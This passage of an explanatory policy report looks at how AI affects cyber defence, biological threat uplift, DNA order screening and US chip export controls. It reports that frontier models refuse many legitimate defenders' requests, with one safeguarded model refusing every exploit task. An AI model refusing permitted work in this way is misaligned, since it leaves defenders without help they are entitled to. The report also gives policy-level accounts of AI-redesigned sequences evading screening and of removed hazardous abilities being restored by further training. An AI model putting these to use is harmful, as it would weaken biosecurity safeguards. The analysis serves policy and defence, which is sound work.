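Large software companies are the defenders that gain most from AI. They have the source code, the staff to review what AI finds, and often early access to the best models. Their customers, including those who know nothing about AI, also gain when updates arrive automatically.

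Among attackers, less skilled criminals probably gain more from advanced AI than experts do, because it can now help them with work they could not do themselves. A state with a large hacking service already has the expertise. It gains the ability to attack more targets at once, but it may lose some of the software flaws it has been keeping secret for later use, since defenders who search the same code could find and fix them.

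Organisations that depend on old software and patch slowly are likely to be harmed first. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, has similarly warned about those that neglect basic security. Some have little choice but to patch slowly. The industrial security company Dragos put a frontier model on a mock power plant network with almost no instructions, and the model found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software for the devices that protect the grid from faults. A utility may be unable to fix such software until it can safely take equipment out of service, so it could know about a flaw for months before removing it.

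Woodward and Rogoyski compare a country cut off from frontier models to an organisation that has fallen behind in this way. The comparison is a little too bleak, since the country would still receive fixes for shared software such as Linux and Firefox. The country would have more trouble examining the systems that only its own ministries and utilities use.

Even defenders in countries with access can lose out when safeguards block their requests along with attackers'. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from frontier models. In an OpenAI test of building remote exploits, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, with the safeguards OpenAI applies to most approved defenders, refused them all. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that such refusals put them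 at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

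## Biological threats and defences

Unlike a cyberattack, which can take place entirely on computers, a biological attack requires someone to make a physical agent and release it. Policy reports usually divide this process into five steps: gaining knowledge, getting materials, learning laboratory skills, producing enough of the agent, and releasing it. Attackers have to complete all five, so AI matters most if it helps with the step that would otherwise have stopped them.

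| Step | What AI can affect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Finding, explaining and combining published science | Strong results on written tests |
| Materials | Getting an order past a supplier's checks | Computer studies exposed gaps, and suppliers have repaired some of them |
| Laboratory skill | Advice when experiments fail; control of laboratory robots | Modest help at most for novices in the largest trial |
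| Production | Advice on making larger quantities | No study had tested this by May 2026 |
| Release | General planning | Little public evidence |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI so far helps mainly with the digital part of biological work. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, so they may let novices attempt tasks that used to require training. Biological design tools learn from protein or DNA sequences and propose new ones. A novice could do little with a new sequence, but a specialist might use it to make something that does not exist in nature.

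### What chatbots know

Researchers measure the danger from chatbots as uplift, which is how much better someone performs a harmful task with AI than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Much of the concern about uplift comes from written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22%. The best model tested in early 2025 scored 43.8%, and METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

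Novices with AI help scored 28% on the test, higher than the unaided experts but well below the models alone. Much of the models' knowledge therefore did not reach the novices.

Early studies of written attack plans found little uplift, while later ones found more.

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 100 participants | Written answers about creating a biological threat | At most a mild gain, not statistically significant |
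| RAND, teams posing as attackers | Attack plans | No significant difference in viability |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Written plans | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times those without AI |
| 57 novices, several models of 2025 | Eight sets of computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone |

The last two results come from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies. The studies used different tasks and scoring, so better models may not explain all of the rise. None of the studies required participants to make anything.

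### The laboratory trial

The largest trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less uplift. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 used the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 used the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants received training in safety and in using chatbots, but not in the laboratory work.

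The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is consistent with mid-2025 models giving novices no advantage or more than doubling their chances.

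So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The team also gave participants a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

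### Why the tests and the trial disagree

Experts write the questions in a virology test and include the relevant facts, but a novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and that both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show how to handle a pipette or what healthy cells look like, both of which are hard to explain in text.

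Help with one step also achieves little if another step stops most people. Suppose someone has a 55% chance of completing the first of three tasks, a 20% chance of completing the second and a 50% chance of completing the third. The chance of completing all three is 5.5%. If AI raises only the first chance, from 55% to 69%, the overall chance becomes 6.9%. A trial of this size could not detect that difference.

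Many people took the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice, protects the public. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues dispute part of this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* For one core task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested a 21% success rate for the hands-on work. The participants' notebooks, however, showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method, which raises the rate to 41%. Many of the others had failed at a step that requires no manual skill, and the models had often given them wrong advice.

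The 41% figure may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. But if bad advice caused many of the failures, better models could remove that obstacle even if novices' laboratory skills didn't improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

### Evidence on 2026 models

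No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have reported results by early December. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the 2025 trial, planned to publish a follow-up later in the year. Developers released four frontier models with better biological skills in the six months it took to publish the 2025 trial, so trial results tend to be out of date by the time they are published.

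In Anthropic's tests, experts with doctorates who used the newer Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and produced better experimental plans than experts who used only the internet. But every plan contained an error serious enough to make it fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 40% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and often needed only a one-sentence hint to produce the relevant knowledge. This suggests that the models may help an expert who can supply the hint more than a novice who cannot. However, the test has only 20 tasks, and a reasonable choice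 could differ from the laboratory's.

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. CB-2 covers helping more expert teams to make novel weapons that could do even greater damage. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This is consistent with the 2025 trial, which tested much older models on people with almost no training. But the thresholds depend on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as significant help, and the company is assessing its own product. A successful trial with novices would be stronger evidence for the CB-1 finding than more written tests.

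### What design tools add for experts

In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* reports that the researchers made and tested 285 designs, of which 16 worked, and that some of the new viruses reproduced faster than the natural virus they were based on. One contained a protein from a more distantly related virus, a change that human engineers had tried and failed to make work.

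Sceptics think the result is a poor guide to the danger to people. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the pseudonymous biology writer eukaryote (2026) argues that the model mostly reproduced what it had seen because the researchers had trained it so heavily on close relatives of one virus. In *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, the virologist Wain-Hobson adds that the model learned from more than 14,000 related genomes, whereas very few examples exist of an animal virus adapting to spread between people. A model may be unable to learn what enables this adaptation from so few examples. Scientists also cannot reliably predict a virus's behaviour from its genes, so a designer would still have to make and test many candidates.

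The tools are improving, though. Radical Numerics, a company founded by members of the team behind the earlier models, says that 69.9% of its designs with 11 to 15 changes to one viral protein worked, compared with 4.8% of random variants. According to TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026), the company announced in October that a patient with a drug-resistant bacterial infection had received some of these viruses, but it has not published the outcome. The 69.9% is not directly comparable with the earlier 16 out of 285, because changing one protein is much easier than designing a whole genome.

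Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. Such a pathogen would need several properties at once, including the ability to reproduce in people, spread between them and evade their immunity. Design tools therefore seem most likely to help well-equipped specialists first. The distinction between design tools and chatbots may fade, because AI agents can now operate design tools and laboratory robots. In one set of experiments, a robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. Such robots could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, if novices could get access to them.

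### Why defence takes longer

A software company can send out a patch within days of writing it, but a vaccine has to go through human trials, manufacture and delivery to each person. This process was slow during the COVID-19 pandemic, even with exceptional funding and effort.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan |
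| January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's experimental vaccine |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| 8 December 2020 | Britain begins vaccinating the public |
| End of 2021 | Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries have had a dose |

Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but Britain first authorised a COVID-19 vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the genome. By then more than 1.5 million people had died worldwide. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, and the mumps vaccine of the 1960s was unusually quick at about four. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have vaccines ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Meeting that target would depend on having factories, trial networks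 and research on related viruses in place beforehand.

AI can shorten vaccine design or help scientists prepare for several viruses at once. Cara (2026), in *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working*, reports that a vaccine designed with AI to protect against many coronaviruses passed its first human trial in June, where it appeared safe and produced an immune response to several of them. Larger trials still have to show that it prevents disease. If such vaccines work, people could receive them before an outbreak, but they will not help against a pathogen from a family that nobody prepared for.

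Surveillance, such as testing sewage or sequencing samples from hospital patients, can give other measures more time. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 30 days earlier means detecting it when it is 64 times smaller. The same growth would multiply infections about a million times in 100 days if nothing slowed it down, so even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late to contain such an outbreak by itself.

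Masks, respirators and clean air can work against an airborne pathogen before scientists have identified it, but they have to be available when an outbreak starts. In March 2020, when hospitals were running short, the WHO asked industry to increase production of protective equipment by 40%. Protective equipment is one of the few biological defences that a government can prepare before it knows which pathogen it will face.

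### Does biology favour the attacker?

The argument that AI favours biological attackers is that they have a smaller task than defenders. A contagious agent spreads by itself after one successful release, while defenders have to protect millions or billions of people. AI could speed up an attacker's research more than it speeds up the human trials and deliveries that defenders depend on. The attacker can also choose an agent for which no vaccine exists.

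The counterargument starts with how rarely anyone has completed the earlier steps. Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons before its 1995 sarin attack, despite having money, laboratories and scientifically trained members. Few groups have had comparable resources, and fewer still have wanted to start an epidemic that could reach their own supporters. The novices in the 2025 trial were given a ready laboratory, yet almost 95% of those with AI did not complete the core tasks.

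This record is reassuring, but it depends on expertise remaining scarce. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, thinks people should not dismiss the fact that some novices made a virus at all. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British think tank, says people with advanced degrees in biology might be more likely to benefit from AI than complete novices. A small team whose members know most of what they need could use a chatbot to fill the gaps, and an insider at a laboratory already has the materials. States gain relatively less because they have their own experts, though a small improvement to a large programme could matter more.

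Even a large uplift need not increase the risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a five-fold uplift. This is an opinion about a rare event with very little data behind it, but the number of people who want to cause an outbreak, and their access to materials, would plausibly limit the effect of better advice.

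On balance, attackers have the advantage once they release a contagious agent, but reaching that point is still difficult. Defenders therefore have good reason to concentrate on the steps before release.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If it finds a match, staff can ask what the DNA is for and refuse the order if the answer is unsatisfactory. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, if any, and continues to work after a developer has published a model's weights.

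AI design tools exposed a weakness in these checks. A protein can sometimes keep its function even if much of its sequence changes, so a redesigned version may no longer resemble anything in the database. A team at Microsoft designed 76,000 altered sequences and found that existing screening software did not reliably detect them. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and their updates substantially improved detection. The researchers never made the sequences, partly because others might have mistaken this for weapons development, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Chan and colleagues expect better design tools to require further updates, and recommend checking what a sequence does as well as what it resembles.

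Suppliers can also miss a dangerous order that a customer has divided among several companies, because each company sees only its own part. Sharing records between companies would help, but customers want to keep commercial research secret. Systems such as SecureDNA can check an order against a protected database without revealing either the customer's sequence or the database. Laboratories can also make DNA on benchtop machines, where no outside supplier sees the order, so it goes unscreened unless the machine has screening built in.

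Until recently, screening in the United States was voluntary. A policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and new benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must check customers and orders. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the government will phase in the rules over 340 days. Biosecurity experts welcomed the rules but pointed to several gaps. The policy does not cover researchers without federal funding, applies only within the United States, and leaves existing benchtop machines in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. It also assigns much of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) without guaranteeing funding.

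NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the screening requirements to everyone. Suppliers might screen all customers anyway, because one system is simpler to run than two. But an attacker would look for a supplier that did not, so screening at the least careful companies matters more than the average. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030: more than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if both targets were met, some suppliers would still not screen well, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep outsiders from learning which ones they are.

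Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and member states. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, point out that United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to adopt effective laws against the spread of biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups.

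### Vetted access to design tools

A chatbot can refuse a request that sounds malicious, but a model that works only with DNA or protein sequences receives no information about why a user wants one. Developers therefore have to use safeguards outside the model, such as keeping it on their own computers, giving access to researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked, recording what users do, and screening the sequences it produces.

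Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the advanced tools it examined in detail and classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The survey found no relationship between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how tightly its developer controlled access. Many developers seem to have published their tools out of habit, without weighing the risk.

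Open tools let scientists check one another's work and adapt models to diseases that companies neglect. Vetting can exclude capable researchers at small or little-known institutions. Both are reasons to require vetting only for tools with the most dangerous abilities. Most programs for designing enzymes or predicting protein shapes lack those abilities. Vetting will also be less effective in fields where a competent team can train a similar tool cheaply, as Pilz and colleagues feared.

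Governments can also restrict what scientists do with the designs. Wain-Hobson reports that a 2026 US policy on high-risk research prohibits scientists from turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens. The policy applies to legitimate laboratories, where accidents can happen, but is unlikely to deter a terrorist.

### Removing hazardous data

Developers can also leave dangerous biological data out of a model's training set. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses known to infect humans from the training data for their open DNA model. Another group later trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses and restored a modest ability to predict how one virus evades immunity. Testers of ESM3, a protein model, often got it to reconstruct known hazardous proteins even though its developers had removed related sequences from the training data.

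Someone who wants to restore a missing ability still needs suitable data, computing power and knowledge of how to train models. Researchers have tried altering a model's weights to make further training less effective, but informed attackers recovered some of the ability. Researchers have also developed ways to remove knowledge from chatbots after training. One method lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge but left most of its other abilities intact. The model may still produce the hazardous information in response to different questions or after a little more training, so a low score does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

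A developer could avoid hindering vaccine research by training a separate version on the full data and giving it only to vetted laboratories. Wain-Hobson says that data on how viruses adapt to people is scarce. If he is right, controlling access to the few datasets that exist might reduce the risk more than filtering the vast public collections of DNA, provided that nobody has already published those datasets.

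## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

Screening DNA orders is practical because laboratories buy a physical product from a limited number of suppliers. AI developers also depend on a physical product, chips, which even fewer companies can make. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The most advanced machines for making them come only from the Dutch company ASML. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from three companies. This memory is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A government with influence over these companies can affect how much computing power everyone else gets.

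Officials can also count and track chips, and smugglers can't copy them as they could copy a model's weights. Data centres big enough for the largest training runs use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

The United States controls exports of advanced chips through licences. Before shipping a chip, the seller has to establish how powerful it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If the rules require a licence for that combination, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS may decide case by case or start from a presumption of denial, which means it will usually refuse. It can also send an individual company an "is-informed letter" to notify it that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer.

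The buyer may also need a licence to resell the chip. Because the United States claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, shipping a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia can require a US licence.

### How the rules measure a chip

The rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths roughly comparable. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts.

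Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

A second measure, performance density, is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processing silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a density of about 19.4. Under the October 2023 rules, a data-centre chip is in the most tightly controlled group if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could avoid this group by splitting an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960. The density test keeps these chips in the group because each still has a density of about 19.4.

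Neither measure accounts for memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368, 15% of the H100's, but it can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with the H100's 3,350. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a language model has to read the weights it is using from memory. If those weights take up 32 gigabytes, an H20 can produce at most 125 tokens a second for a single user, and an H100 about 105. The H100 is far better for training and for serving many users at once, but a chip with a low TPP can still be good at running a finished model.

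### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded a processing limit and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the processing speed of the H100 but slower connections, and sold it legally in China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls by replacing the test of connection speed with one of performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits.

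In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group, and would have controlled the weights of some models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to JD Supra (2025). In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

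US policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July the government agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same total processing performance (TPP), which is nearly seven times that of the H20.

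The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 in January. It limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, and requires Chinese buyers to screen anyone who wants to use the chips remotely.

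The abandoned Diffusion Rule had moved an older requirement, covering sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, to a different part of the regulations, so companies asked whether that requirement still applied. BIS said in May 2026 guidance that it did. A seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Holland & Knight, 2026). A Chinese company therefore could not get around the controls by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, though it could still try to rent computing power.

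### Renting instead of buying

A company that rents out AI computing power, sometimes called a neocloud, buys servers and installs them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. A customer in China connects over the internet, uploads its data and code, trains a model and downloads the weights, all without any chip entering China.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of AI chips as controls on China tightened. The October 2023 rules restricted exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention computing time. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it sent the user no goods, software or technology.

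The Singapore company Megaspeed, a large customer of Nvidia, is one of these neoclouds. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China. La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of about $12 billion for the chips that Megaspeed allegedly sent to China between March 2024 and June 2025. Smuggling and renting can look the same because both start with a company in Southeast Asia buying thousands of chips. To tell them apart, an investigator has to check whether the chips are still in the data centre and who is using them.

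### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule to restrict this kind of rental. It took effect on 19 November, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this is a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

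The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

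A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). For Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, the limit is about 330 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips among them.

Suppliers must investigate their customers' customers, because under US export law knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. They must find out what checks a data centre makes and whether restricted companies own or control any of its users. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers an unrestricted customer that rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company, so the Chinese company should not be able to avoid the rule by hiring an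 intermediary.

The duty continues after the sale, so a data centre that starts with European customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company needs its own licence. Data centres that already provided this much before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

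It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these "do not pose the same national security threat". The computing power must be used only for recommender systems, and companies that rely on the exemption must file a report with BIS. The exemption depends on accurate reporting because the same chips can train other models.

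A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. American companies' own facilities in these countries are exempt if the exporter reports its shipments every month. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Another part makes it harder for foreign chip designers without BIS clearance to have advanced chips manufactured. Without this restriction, a Chinese company could order chips through a front.

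John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The most alarming part for companies that thought they were renting chips legally may be BIS's claim that exporting chips to a data centre used mainly by a restricted company has required a licence since 2023. BIS defines main use as more than half of the data centre's computing power, and advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable. BIS's earlier advice will help anyone who challenges them in court, as will its past support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer authority over rentals.

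### What the limit still allows

Some useful training is possible with fewer than 750 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the full training run for its 2024 model V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing speed as H100s. With 750 chips, the run would have taken about five months. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which China's draft export controls would apply, would take more than ten years if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed for 16-bit numbers. The limit therefore rules out training the largest models on rented chips, but it allows training smaller models and improving existing ones.

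A Chinese company might also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Training one model this way would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model would be much easier, since each group of chips can serve different users. According to Morrison Foerster, how the rule counts computing power across sites is one of the main points on which the industry should comment.

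The United States has little direct power over a foreign data centre that already has its chips, but the operator will probably want more chips, which BIS can block. On 30 November Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

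### Smuggling and location checks

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of a server, the $12 billion attributed to Megaspeed would be about 300,000 chips. That would put one company at the upper end of their range. However, the Megaspeed figure covers sixteen months rather than twelve, and the investigation has not finished.

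In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion of servers and other AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarises an NBC report. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions that Nvidia's B300, which the US has not approved for China, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Cases like these show that smuggling happens on a large scale, but a rise in cases could mean either more smuggling or better enforcement.

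The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the bill: inspecting data centres, having companies attest to a chip's location, or having the chip respond to a signal.

The last option can work by timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than:

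maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler could delay the response, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. A slow response does not prove smuggling, because network congestion can also cause it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology, so they would profit if it passed.

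Neoclouds outside the United States must now run an Nvidia tool called Fleet Intelligence, so that they can show BIS auditors which chips they have and where those chips are. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. This is a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold, and other kinds of foreign buyers do not have to use the tool.

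Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill allows "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming could borrow chips to replace missing ones. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip, so it doesn't address rentals. Smugglers can keep stolen chips off the internet, and the manufacturer will then know from the missing signal that something may be wrong, but not where the chips have gone. Smugglers may also try to extract the secret key that a chip uses for its signature and use it to answer the check from another machine. After a check fails, someone still has to recover the chips, disable them or refuse further sales to the buyer.

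Congress had not passed the bill by 3 December. Several lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

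### How far the controls have held China back

The United States has far more computing power than China. In a 2025 dataset of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found about 75% of the performance in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and it counted chips by location, so computing power that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese.

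China's own factories have not made up the shortfall. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip at the time had a TPP of about 12,000, so even if Huawei made only that chip, the total processing power would have equalled that of about 150,000 H100s. That is close to Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for one year of smuggling.

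Other analysts thought Huawei could make several times as many, and in September 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its best chips in 2026. Even so, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's output in 2026 would have only about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. He expected this percentage to be slightly lower than in 2025 because Nvidia was growing faster.

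Yet Chinese companies have released models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which trail the best American models by months rather than years, so critics can reasonably ask what the controls have achieved. The controls may have limited the size of Chinese models' training runs, since none of those released by October had reached 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek had little reason to invent a shortage that its competitors and customers would hear about.

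The released models are also a poor test of strict controls, because their developers have had legal H800s and H20s, rented chips, probably smuggled ones, and perhaps the outputs of American models. Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been without them. If Chinese models fell further behind after the November rule cut off large rentals, that would be evidence that access to chips mattered. If the lag stayed the same for a year or two despite good enforcement, the case for the controls would be much weaker, at least as a way to slow training.

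### What the controls are for

Governments may want to slow a rival's AI training, limit how much the rival can use AI, or keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals and terrorists. Chip controls do not serve these aims equally well.

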